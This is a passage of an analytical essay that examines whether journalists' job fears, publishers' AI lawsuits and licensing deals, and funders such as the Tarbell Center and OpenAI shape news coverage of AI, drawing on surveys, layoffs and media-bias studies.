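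In their published instructions, Piper and Pearman asked the models how each story presents AI, but many of the comparison articles barely mention AI. It isn't clear what the models were rating in those cases, so the 40.8% is only a rough measure of how negative other news was.

### The writers' strike and the essays of 2025

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, was on strike from May to September 2023, and its demands included limits on AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't replace writers with AI or require them to use it, and writers who choose to use it must get standard rates.

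The Column's *As TV Writers Strike, US Media Uncritically Echoes Film Studio Execs* accused the press of overstating the threat from AI. It argued that studios would save no labor because somebody has to rewrite the machine's draft, and rewriting is writing. It conceded that AI might take over form emails and marketing copy, but argued that this had little to do with screenwriting or journalism. AI has become a much better writer since 2023, so the technical part of the argument is less convincing now.

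According to The Column, reporters exaggerated what AI could do because they believed studio executives, rather than out of self-interest. The executives were in the middle of a negotiation and had every reason to make writers feel replaceable. Striking writers had conflicting interests, because warning the public that AI endangered their jobs helped them, but telling the studios that AI was any good at writing weakened their position.

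Two years later, writers took up the subject in the first person. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, an editorial republished from the literary magazine n+1, calls the genre the "AI-and-I essay" and counts more than a dozen in The New Yorker alone between April and July 2025. In a typical essay, a writer or professor describes students cheating with chatbots, tries one out, is uneasily impressed, and concludes that machines can't match human imperfection. The essays' headlines were about reading, college writing and the humanities, with little about pay.

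Those essays are good evidence of selective emphasis. The editorial notes that AI threatens mass unemployment among copywriters, translators, illustrators and customer service staff, but gives them only one sentence before turning to "those of us working in reading- and writing-heavy fields".

Two other explanations account for some of the imbalance. Personal essays are about the writer's own life, and few call-center workers write for The New Yorker. The editorial also suggests that the media are fixated on AI in education partly because American schools and colleges are so unequal and therefore so vulnerable to the technology, which would make the attention at least partly deserved.

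If writers were exaggerating to protect themselves, their essays were an odd way to do it. The editorial criticizes the authors for giving in too easily, and it urges editors to refuse AI writing and shame people for using it. It also wrongly predicted that AI's improvement would stall after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Occupational interest would also be expected to produce wishful thinking about a rival, which leads writers to play down a risk.

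### A ratio that nobody has calculated

Writers get disproportionate attention if their share of job-loss stories is larger than their share of the workers at risk. No one seems to have counted job-loss stories by occupation. Researchers generally sort news by topic instead. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), for example, found some discussion of displaced workers, but it was not a dominant subject.

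The number of workers at risk is also hard to pin down. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) defines a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, and scores each American occupation from 0 to 1. Its main count, adjusted to match how people use Anthropic's model Claude, is 30.1 million workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The most widely used earlier ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues made with GPT-4 in 2023, give 36.2 million. The two sets of ratings differ mostly on tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software that nobody has built yet. The 2023 ratings give 5.5 million exposed workers if those tasks count for nothing and 74.1 million if they count in full.

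An invented example shows how this affects the ratio of a job's share of stories to its share of exposed workers. Suppose 30.1 million workers count as exposed, including all 300,000 writers and all 3 million phone agents, and that out of 1,000 job-loss stories, 60 are about writers and 30 about phone agents. Writers are then 1.0% of exposed workers and get 6% of the stories, a ratio of 6.0. Phone agents are 10% of exposed workers and get 3% of the stories, a ratio of 0.30.

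| How exposure is measured | Exposed US workers | Ratio for writers (invented) | Ratio for phone agents (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 ratings, unbuilt software counts for nothing | 5.5 million | 1.1 | 0.055 |
| Mouchel and colleagues, usual setting | 30.1 million | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| 2023 ratings, usual setting | 36.2 million | 7.2 | 0.36 |
| 2023 ratings, unbuilt software counts in full | 74.1 million | 14.8 | 0.74 |

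Depending on the measure, the press has given these writers either about the attention they deserve or fifteen times too much. But in every row the writers' ratio is 20 times the phone agents', because the total cancels out. Comparing two occupations is therefore much safer than judging one alone, provided both count as exposed. Some occupations don't meet that condition. Mouchel and colleagues changed the exposure rating for court reporters from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings to 0.21, and for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86.

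Mouchel and colleagues have already collected a usable set of stories. To help their models rate tasks, they gathered more than 32,000 articles on AI and related technology, published by 47 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. They warn that such reporting is probably uneven across occupations, and the ratio would measure that unevenness. Someone would still have to pick out the job-loss stories, record which workers each one is about, and decide how to treat borderline pieces, such as a New Yorker essay on the future of reading. With 1,000 stories, random error on a 6% share is about 0.75 percentage points, which is small compared with a twentyfold gap.

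Counting displaced workers would be better than counting exposed ones, since a job that AI could speed up may be safe. The available estimates of displacement are national totals. *AI used against Associated Press and ProPublica journalists*, an article in the labor newspaper People's World, cites Goldman Sachs estimates that AI caused 5,000 to 10,000 American layoffs a month in 2025, and a forecast of 16,000 a month for 2026. That forecast, which comes to 192,000 a year or about 0.6% of the 30.1 million exposed workers, doesn't count writers separately.

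### Whether the worry is warranted

Economists at the universities of Copenhagen and Chicago surveyed Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, in late 2023 and again in 2024, with 25,000 people in each round. Waugh (2025), in *Study finds journalists are on AI frontline*, reports that chatbots had not yet had a significant effect on journalists' earnings or recorded hours. Of the journalists, 67% said the tools saved time, though only a few minutes a day, and 12.6% said they had made the job more satisfying, compared with 30.5% of software developers.

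This result concerns weaker AI than exists now, in one country with strong worker protections. It is still relevant to the coverage that Piper and Pearman studied, which ended in September 2024. If Danish newsrooms were at all typical, journalists who wrote gloomily about AI and the media in those years were mostly anticipating losses that hadn't happened to them.

By late 2026 the losses looked more real. McClatchy, a chain of 30 American newspapers, laid off at least 90 unionized staff in September. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. Weaver (2026) reports in *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs* that the Bee lost seven reporters and an editor. The company told the Idaho union that a lack of money for wages was not the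 reason for the cuts. Earlier in the year it had introduced an AI tool that mostly turns staff-written articles into summaries.

Brooker (2026) reports in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* that The Telegraph in London announced up to 100 job cuts in October while promising to become a "global, AI-powered" business.

It is hard to say how many of these job cuts AI caused. A tool that summarizes articles can't cover a city council, so the laid-off reporters in Tacoma and Miami who did that work lost their jobs because of how McClatchy chose to spend its money, some of which went to AI. The Telegraph had a new owner, and new owners often cut staff.

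Newspapers have been shrinking for two decades for reasons unrelated to language models. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, once earned most of its revenue from big newspaper companies and now gets 10% from them, according to Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (2026). More than 120 of its staff received buyout offers in April. In November it planned an ordinary offshoring of eight American photo-editing jobs to India, Katz (2026) reports in *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India*.

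AI may do more damage to journalism by taking readers than by taking over tasks. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google searches sent a third less traffic to a sample of more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year before. Chatbots and AI summaries that answer questions directly are a likely cause, though probably not the only one.

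The 2026 evidence makes journalists' concern for their trade reasonable. It also shows that they have a larger and more personal stake in AI than they did in 2024, when the content analyses of their stories end. If occupational interest does affect coverage, the effect should be bigger now, but without newer analyses nobody knows whether it is.

### Wary staff and keener owners

Owners and managers of news organizations are generally more optimistic about AI than their writers. In the Reuters Institute survey, 34% of the most senior journalists, who set long-term strategy, saw AI as a large opportunity, more than twice the share among all respondents. But 53% of the senior group called it a large threat.

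Tani (2026), in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP*, described the conflict over AI at the news agency from leaked messages in March. Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI products at the AP, told colleagues that "resistance is futile" and that many editors would prefer an article written by AI. She imagined reporters collecting quotes at an event and letting a language model write the story. One reporter called the attitude to human writing "insulting and abhorrent". The AP said the exchange did not reflect its overall position.

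Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, repeatedly told staff at Business Insider and Politico that news organizations would almost certainly fail if they didn't embrace AI. In June his company completed its purchase of The Telegraph, and the job cuts there followed less than four months later.

The division is more about the terms of using AI than about whether to use it at all. Nobody pushed for a complete ban in contract talks between McClatchy and its Pacific Northwest unions, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Some journalism teachers are enthusiastic about AI. Tom Rosenstiel, co-author of a standard journalism textbook, argues in a 2026 book that the press should run toward AI so that serious news organizations help shape how it is used. But he told the Review that he did not want AI to write stories.

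Reporters' and owners' interests in AI can conflict at the same newspaper, and owners hire the editors. Journalists can therefore have strong fears about AI that barely show in the coverage. One way to see the difference would be to compare staff reporters' stories with the newspaper's unsigned editorials, which represent the views of its owner or editorial board.

### Whether writers overrate the threat to writers

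*Chatbots as Artificial Intermediaries* (2025), an article in *Journalism Studies*, says that journalists perhaps have the most at stake in their livelihoods and would naturally feel an impulse to lean into hype about AI. This is an assumption of the article, not a finding, and translators might dispute that journalists have the most at stake.

It also differs from The Column's charge. If fear causes the exaggeration, reporters should overstate AI's abilities mainly in their own line of work. If trust in executives causes it, they should overstate them wherever a company has something to sell, in radiology and trucking as much as in screenwriting. The flattering business coverage of the past decade fits the second explanation better.

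A few writers have admitted that their professional stake affects what they cover. In *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*, Edroso, who has a day job in trade journalism, says AI's arrival there prompted three years of writing about it. Edroso accepts that AI has legitimate uses but leaves them out, partly because publicists already get them into the press and partly because they mostly fall outside the humanities. By this account, occupational interest led to selective emphasis, though there is no sign that anything in the essays is false. One newsletter writer is weak evidence about newsrooms, where editors choose many of the subjects.

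The usual defense of this coverage is that AI affects writers before it affects other people. The facts support this fairly well. In the Danish study, only marketing and software development were ahead of journalism in adopting chatbots. A reporter whose employer has started turning staff articles into machine-made summaries has learned something about how companies introduce AI that could also help people in other jobs, such as accountants.

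Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that people whose work shapes public understanding, including journalists and academics, have a special responsibility to question who controls AI and who benefits from it, and not to repeat companies' claims that its spread is inevitable. Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft are among its donors, but the article does little to serve their interests.

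The duty it describes covers warehouse and call-center workers as much as essayists, which makes it wider than the one many writers have taken up. Writers who saw AI early in their own trade also learned little from that about how it will affect others. A columnist knows what a chatbot does to an opinion piece but has no special knowledge of a phone agent's job.

The self-interest in this argument is most obvious when unions make it. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the largest American union of news workers, told Fast Company that publishers shouldn't embrace something unpopular that people think is bad for society, and should "focus on humans that are telling stories" (Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). Protecting his members' jobs also serves the public's interest in local reporting in places such as Boise, but it won't always.

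The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories, but the union says this leaves copy editors and photographers unprotected. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*, reports that union members picketed the newspaper's offices in September to demand a guarantee that AI won't replace any newsroom job. Reporters already had much of the protection they needed and were asking for the same for colleagues who don't write.

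## Publishers that sue AI companies and publishers that sell to them

Publishers have a stake in AI separate from their reporters'. AI companies trained their models on news articles, and publishers have responded by suing them, selling them licenses, or doing both with different companies. If an employer's interest shapes coverage, these lawsuits and deals should affect how publishers' outlets cover AI. Their effects are easier to test than those of a reporter's fear of losing work, because the lawsuits and deals have known dates. Hardly anyone has done this for AI, but researchers have tested whether owners' interests affect coverage of other subjects, with mixed results.

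### What the lawsuits are worth

The Times's 2023 lawsuit accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles without permission. The companies' main defense is fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Other publishers, including the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, which owns the technology site CNET, have made similar claims in the same New York litigation. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked the judge to rule for them without a trial. The publishers filed a brief opposing that request on October 23, 2026 (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The judge had not ruled on it by November 2 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

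The publishers say the companies infringed 10.8 million works. US law usually sets a minimum of $750 per work for owners who choose fixed damages, so if a court counted every work separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, but the publishers could also win nothing. In a separate case over books, a judge found that Anthropic's training was fair use but its use of pirated copies was not, and the company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

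Each side accuses the other of self-interest. In September, the US Justice Department backed OpenAI in the New York Times copyright lawsuit, warning about "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies" (The New Indian Express, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). On October 30, OpenAI accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday" and published excerpts from 20 briefs that supported its position.

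OpenAI chose its briefs selectively. Rijo points out that it included none that supported the publishers. OpenAI also left out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which thought that training was probably fair use but that copying web pages into a chatbot's answers probably wasn't. The trade group News/Media Alliance filed a brief for the publishers. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, also signed it, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*.

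### What the deals are worth

The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and many publishers followed. Counts of the deals vary. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280, but it includes deals with all kinds of rights holders and cites a web page from February 2025. Rob Kelly, who tracks these agreements, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In the spring, a running list by the British trade publication Press Gazette, *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), had 41 entries for deals and 23 for lawsuits, and some entries covered many publishers. In October Google signed more than 400 publications at once, so any total depends on how one counts those agreements.

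The amounts are modest for large publishers. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. News Corp's OpenAI deal was reportedly worth $250 million or more over five years, and it later signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. The two deals total roughly $100 million a year, while the company's revenue is more than $8 billion. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, or about 1% of the newspaper's revenue. Licensing income costs little to earn, so it makes up a larger share of profit than of revenue.

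Many publishers both sue AI companies and sell to them, as these examples from Press Gazette and from Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* show. Perplexity runs an AI search service, and Cohere is a Canadian AI start-up.

| Publisher | Sells to | Sues |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
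| The Atlantic | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Vox Media | OpenAI | Cohere |
| The Guardian | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon | Cohere |
| CNN | Meta | Perplexity |
| USA Today Co. | Microsoft, Perplexity | OpenAI |

A newspaper can therefore have different incentives toward different AI companies. News Corp, for example, has a reason to go easy on OpenAI but not on Perplexity.

### Owners' interests in other subjects

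The strongest evidence that owners' interests distort news comes from coverage of the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which loosened limits on how many television stations a company could own. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared newspapers whose owners stood to gain from the change with newspapers whose owners did not. According to a textbook chapter, SLCC Pressbooks' *The Contemporary News Media Ecosystem*, 15% of stories in newspapers whose owners stood to gain mentioned any negative consequence of the change, compared with 58% in newspapers whose owners had no television business.

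In *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, Snider and Page studied another part of the same law, one that gave broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. They too concluded that owners' interests affected the news, but advised caution in generalizing because the owners had an extraordinary amount at stake.

*Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) tested whether media outlets favored films from studios with the same owner in their reviews. News Corp then owned both The Wall Street Journal and the studio 20th Century Fox, and Time Warner owned both Time magazine and Warner Bros. DellaVigna and Hermle found no sign of bias after using ratings of individual films to separate it from critics' taste. News Corp's outlets rated Fox films higher than other studios' films, but their critics might simply like the kind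 of film that Fox makes. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Hermle said they could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, in every 13 films.

A simple comparison between owners can therefore mislead. Part of the 43-point gap in the telecommunications study could also reflect other differences between the newspapers, though only very large differences could explain all of it.

The results may also differ because readers can check a film review. Someone who pays to see a bad film on a critic's advice finds out within two hours, and can compare dozens of other reviews. DellaVigna and Hermle thought concern for reputation kept the critics honest. Newspaper readers in 1996 could not easily tell that their paper had left out an argument against the law. The financial stakes also differed, because one generous review earns a studio very little, while the law was worth billions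 to broadcasters.

AI coverage has features of both. The copyright cases could be worth billions, while the deals are worth about 1% of revenue. Readers can try a chatbot, but they can't see an article that an editor decided against.

### The "Make It Fair" campaign

British newspapers have openly campaigned on AI and copyright. On February 25, 2025, almost every national daily ran the same "Make It Fair" cover. It was the last day of a government consultation on a proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition* (Maher, 2025) describes a code on the cover that led readers to the News Media Association, the trade body behind the campaign, and to a form for writing to their member of Parliament.

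The editorials were just as united against the plan. The Sun compared the opt-out to leaving a note asking a gang of jewel thieves not to take the gold. The Guardian called the consultation's terms "far too favourable to big tech", and The Times warned of a "data Wild West". Metro ran the campaign's advertising but no opinion articles. The Financial Times was one of the few to keep its own front page, though its policy chief had told Parliament that the plan would be a huge mistake. Maher quotes no newspaper that supported the government.

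The industry was open about its interest. The editor of the Daily Express told readers that the cause was "designed to protect our industry and its readers". Newspapers usually check one another because they disagree, but here nearly all of them stood to gain from the same outcome. The campaign's material also called AI an "existential threat" to the creative industries, meaning lost income. A researcher who searched the news for that phrase would count this use alongside warnings of human extinction.

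The campaign suggests that publishers remain interested in copyright complaints even when they sell licenses. News Corp, which owns The Sun and The Times, had signed with OpenAI nine months earlier, and The Guardian signed the month of the campaign. If AI companies could copy articles for free, they would have much less reason to pay for them, so a publisher that sells licenses wants strong copyright law as much as one that sues.

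The campaign probably also affected the papers' news reports on copyright, but nobody seems to have measured this. The House of Lords had just added copyright protections to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the House of Commons had yet to vote on them. The Telegraph published an opinion article by Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the protections. The Daily Star's editor argued for the campaign in one of the paper's news stories. The Independent gave its homepage to the campaign and also reported on it as news. Its article *UK newspapers launch campaign against AI copyright plans* (2025) describes these plans as letting technology firms use work "without having to pay or gain a licence", in a sentence that doesn't mention the opt-out.

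A proper study would count how often reports on the bill explained the opt-out, quoted an AI company or gave the government's reasons, and compare the results with those of outlets with no stake. Such outlets would be hard to find in Britain, where the BBC, ITN, Sky and Channel 4 had joined other television companies in opposing the plan. Foreign newspapers would be a better comparison, although many have AI lawsuits or deals of their own.

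### Whether suing or selling changes AI coverage

No published study seems to compare the AI coverage of outlets that sue AI companies, outlets that license content to them and outlets that do neither. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) rated 66% of articles about generative AI as neutral and 28% as positive, and found that national US outlets were more cautious than local and specialized ones. But those groups mix publishers with very different stakes in AI, and publisher size could explain the difference in caution.

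Data from *The Many Morals of AI* could support a rough test of whether lawsuits and deals affect coverage. Of its four North American newspapers, the Times sued partway through the period studied, January 2022 to September 2024. The Wall Street Journal's owner signed with OpenAI in May 2024, and The Washington Post and The Globe and Mail did neither until later. The small excess of cautionary stories in North America didn't depend on any one newspaper, so the Times alone can't have produced it. The test would require comparing each newspaper's coverage before and after its lawsuit or deal, which the researchers didn't do. It would also have to account for the Journal having been friendlier to AI than the Times before either event.

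Publishers that both sue and sell allow a better comparison, because researchers can look at how one newspaper covers two AI companies, which holds the newspaper's politics and readers constant. In an invented example, 30% of a News Corp newspaper's stories about OpenAI, which pays News Corp, are negative, compared with 50% of its stories about Perplexity, which News Corp has sued. If the gap is 15 points at a newspaper with no ties to either company, perhaps because Perplexity behaved worse, News Corp's interests can explain at most 5 of the 20 points. This method needs many stories about Perplexity, which gets much less coverage than OpenAI.

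The Brazilian newspaper Folha could provide another test. It sued OpenAI in August 2025 and by June 2026 had settled in return for a commercial deal. Its financial interest in OpenAI changed within a year, while its owners and readers stayed much the same. If its coverage of OpenAI became friendlier after the settlement and its coverage of Google did not, that would be better evidence of an employer's influence than anything now available.

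Deals also don't go to publishers at random. According to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Large national newspapers differ from small ones in many ways even before they receive any money from AI companies.

### Journalists who criticized their employers' deals

OpenAI announced deals with The Atlantic and Vox Media on the same day in May 2024, and GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reported that journalists objected. Damon Beres, an editor at The Atlantic, called the arrangement a devil's bargain in an article the magazine published. Vox Media's union told the company it had serious concerns about the effect on its members and about the ethics of generative AI.

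Less than two weeks before its own deal with OpenAI, Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of exit agreements that threatened departing OpenAI employees with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company. Executives at the two companies were presumably already talking, so the article is evidence against the idea that such deals stop publishers from criticizing AI companies.

But much of the protest concerned the deals themselves, which affected the journalists' own work. Criticizing the deals served the journalists' professional interests, though it went against their employers' interests. It is less clear that reporters would press as hard over a harm to somebody else, such as a ChatGPT user who got dangerous advice.

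Many newsrooms now disclose these interests in their articles. The Times routinely notes its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI and Microsoft, and Vox and The Wall Street Journal mention their owners' deals with OpenAI. These disclosures help readers judge the article they are reading, but they usually omit how much money is involved and can't show which stories editors never assigned.

Disclosures also miss some stories in which a publisher has a financial interest. A story about a proposed copyright law may affect a publisher's income more than one about a new version of ChatGPT, but it is easier to remember the disclosure when OpenAI's name is in the headline.

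### Which risks a publisher's stake could crowd in or out

Even outlets with no stake in copyright disputes give them some coverage when there are court filings and rulings. A publisher's stake may increase its coverage and affect which part of the dispute it emphasizes. Publishers want payment for the archives they own, while freelance writers and illustrators may care more about whether any of the money reaches them. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a fear that rules requiring AI companies to disclose their training data would mainly help large rights holders and leave individual creators out.

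A suing publisher also has a reason to emphasize evidence that models reproduce articles word for word and that chatbots take its readers, because such evidence strengthens its case. Both claims can be true, and the loss of readers is well documented. *Link economy breaks* (Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to about 100 leading US news sites had fallen to 47.6 million by the summer of 2026, from a peak of around 70 million in 2024.

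A publisher that sells to an AI company may gain when the company does well. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, describes how two companies, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, analyzed 129.3 million citations. On ChatGPT, pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 citations each, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. OpenAI may have signed the publishers that ChatGPT was already likely to cite, and publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no similar advantage on those companies' services. But if the deals do raise citations, publishers with OpenAI deals benefit whenever more people use ChatGPT.

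Axios has a closer tie to OpenAI, which is paying to start thirteen of its local newsletters under a three-year deal and can train models on its free articles. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, said at an event hosted by OpenAI in March that "AI will save local news", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*. Losing an AI deal would be a small setback for a national newspaper, but these newsletters might not survive without OpenAI. Local reporters also cover subjects that matter to AI companies, such as whether a county should approve a new data center. If a partner's money affects coverage, the effect should be easier to find in outlets like these than in The Wall Street Journal.

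An outlet with a stake in a partner's success would most naturally play down harm to the partner's users, since stories about that harm put customers off. The effect on coverage of catastrophic risk is harder to predict, because warnings about it can also make a product seem powerful.

The OpenAI deal does not appear to have made Axios timid in its coverage of the news business. In an Axios newsletter, Fischer reported on falling traffic and blamed technology companies for steering people toward AI. However, that report was about harm to publishers, a group that includes Axios.

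## Reporters paid for by AI safety donors and by AI companies

Unlike licensing deals, which pay publishers for articles they already own, grants usually pay for staff. Donors who worry about AI cover the salaries of reporters who write about it, and AI companies pay for engineers who build tools for newsrooms. If funders' interests shape coverage, these reporters would dwell on the risks that worry their donors, and newsrooms that take AI company money would go easier on the companies. Critics have made both accusations, but none has compared the coverage with that of similar reporters or newsrooms without such funding.

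### The Tarbell Center and its donors

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, in 2022. Its main program is a one-year fellowship, which the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes for applicants. Fellows take a remote course in AI and journalism from June, meet for a week in August, and work as reporters in a host newsroom from September to May. Tarbell pays them $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. The newsrooms interview candidates before the final choice. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian and CBS News. The number of fellows rose from 7 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

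Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune, gave 89% of it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%. Most of the money comes from people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the gravest dangers. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so Tarbell's largest donor may have a commercial interest as well as a moral one.

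The Tarbell Center openly wants to change what the press emphasizes. In an appeal to donors on the fundraising site Manifund, it named AI-enabled bioterrorism, loss of control and mass unemployment as possible dangers, and said it wanted reporters to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. It listed journalists' skepticism about such risks as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover them properly.

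In October 2026 Tarbell moved from paying individuals to paying newsrooms. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would give out $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grant, $480,000, went to Machine Gods, an NPR video podcast from Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to host the Times podcast Hard Fork. Another $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence desk. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and that the new ones will mostly range from $50,000 to $500,000.

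### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One of the recipients, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told an interviewer that the company wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to, according to Futurism. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk at the time, and Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at a three-person policy group called Encode, accused it of using the case as a pretext to target critics. But an OpenAI attorney said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

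OpenAI then made much the same argument about the article. It complained privately to NBC that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and that Tarbell is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. NBC quietly added a disclosure. The dispute became public in December, when *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) appeared on the news site Semafor. Crosson replied that a strict firewall separates Tarbell's funding from its fellows' work, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings.

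OpenAI was right about the funding, and NBC should have told readers from the start. But Manifund's database lists only one grant from the institute, for $150,000, which is about 0.6% of everything Tarbell has received. The institute's share was larger when the story ran, before some of the other money came in, but on these figures it was never a major donor. OpenAI could have made a stronger case about Tarbell's main donors, who share many of the institute's worries.

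The accusation against OpenAI also became news without Tarbell's help. Calvin had published it himself on X, and Fortune (2025) reported it the same day.

Everyone who made or repeated the charge against Tarbell had something to gain from it. OpenAI was the subject of an unflattering story. Semafor competes with the newsrooms that host fellows. It had hosted one earlier in 2025, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Its advice that editors "may want to think twice" about such arrangements also justified its own decision. The conservative Washington Examiner ran a critical article at about the time Semafor started asking questions. In September 2026 it published another, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which tied the donors to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Many of the Examiner's readers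 probably welcome attacks on mainstream newsrooms and supporters of AI regulation.

The people who defended Tarbell had interests too. Editors will accept fellows only if they believe the fellows are independent. Coefficient Giving's spokesperson, Naina Bajekal, used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. Tani asked a leading specialist in nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

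### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI has funded journalism programs since 2023, mainly through two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. It provides part of the funding in cash and part in credits that newsrooms can spend only on OpenAI's own services. OpenAI and Microsoft split the first Lenfest round equally, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* covers both rounds of the American Journalism Project's funding. OpenAI alone paid for the latest Lenfest round, in September 2026, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

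| OpenAI's commitment | Cash | Product credits |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 (OpenAI's half) | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| American Journalism Project, renewal | $5 million | $3 million |
| Lenfest Institute, 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $17.5 million | $15.5 million |

The $33 million total is somewhat more than Tarbell has received from all its donors. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they get newsrooms used to its products. Matt Boggie, the chief technology and product officer of The Philadelphia Inquirer, said the credits had been important for building and running the newspaper's tools. The Inquirer recently used AI to process more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total.

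Unlike Tarbell, which funds reporters, OpenAI funds a Lenfest program that has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 news organizations for two years each. One engineer built a chatbot that searches the Inquirer's archive back to the 1970s. The engineers don't write about OpenAI, so the program could hardly influence a story directly. Any influence would come through gratitude, worry about losing the next grant, or editors' growing comfort with a product they use every day.

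Tom Rubin, who handles intellectual property and content at OpenAI, told Axios that the company is committed to these partnerships because they show that the technology can benefit society. Showing this is a philanthropic aim and also good advertising. But Lenfest won't fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing, a condition that conflicts with the simplest commercial motive.

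### The Pulitzer Center and present harms

A third group of donors wants more reporting on the damage AI already does. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting, runs an AI Accountability Fellowship that gives each journalist up to $25,000, training and mentors for ten months. Fellows usually report for outlets they already work with. The center says in *AI Accountability Network* that it backs stories about AI in policing, medicine, welfare, criminal justice and hiring. The 35 journalists in its first four groups of fellows reported from 29 countries on subjects such as data centers' environmental effects and gig workers who unknowingly train AI systems used for repression.

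The Pulitzer Center announced nine more fellows in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, where it said that large technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". In *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026), it argued that company grants and training programs had made the news industry more dependent on the technology firms that damaged its business.

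The Pulitzer Center also has an interest here, since it competes with the Tarbell Center for donors and applicants. In an older appeal for donations, Tarbell said it hoped to match the Pulitzer Center in size and impact.

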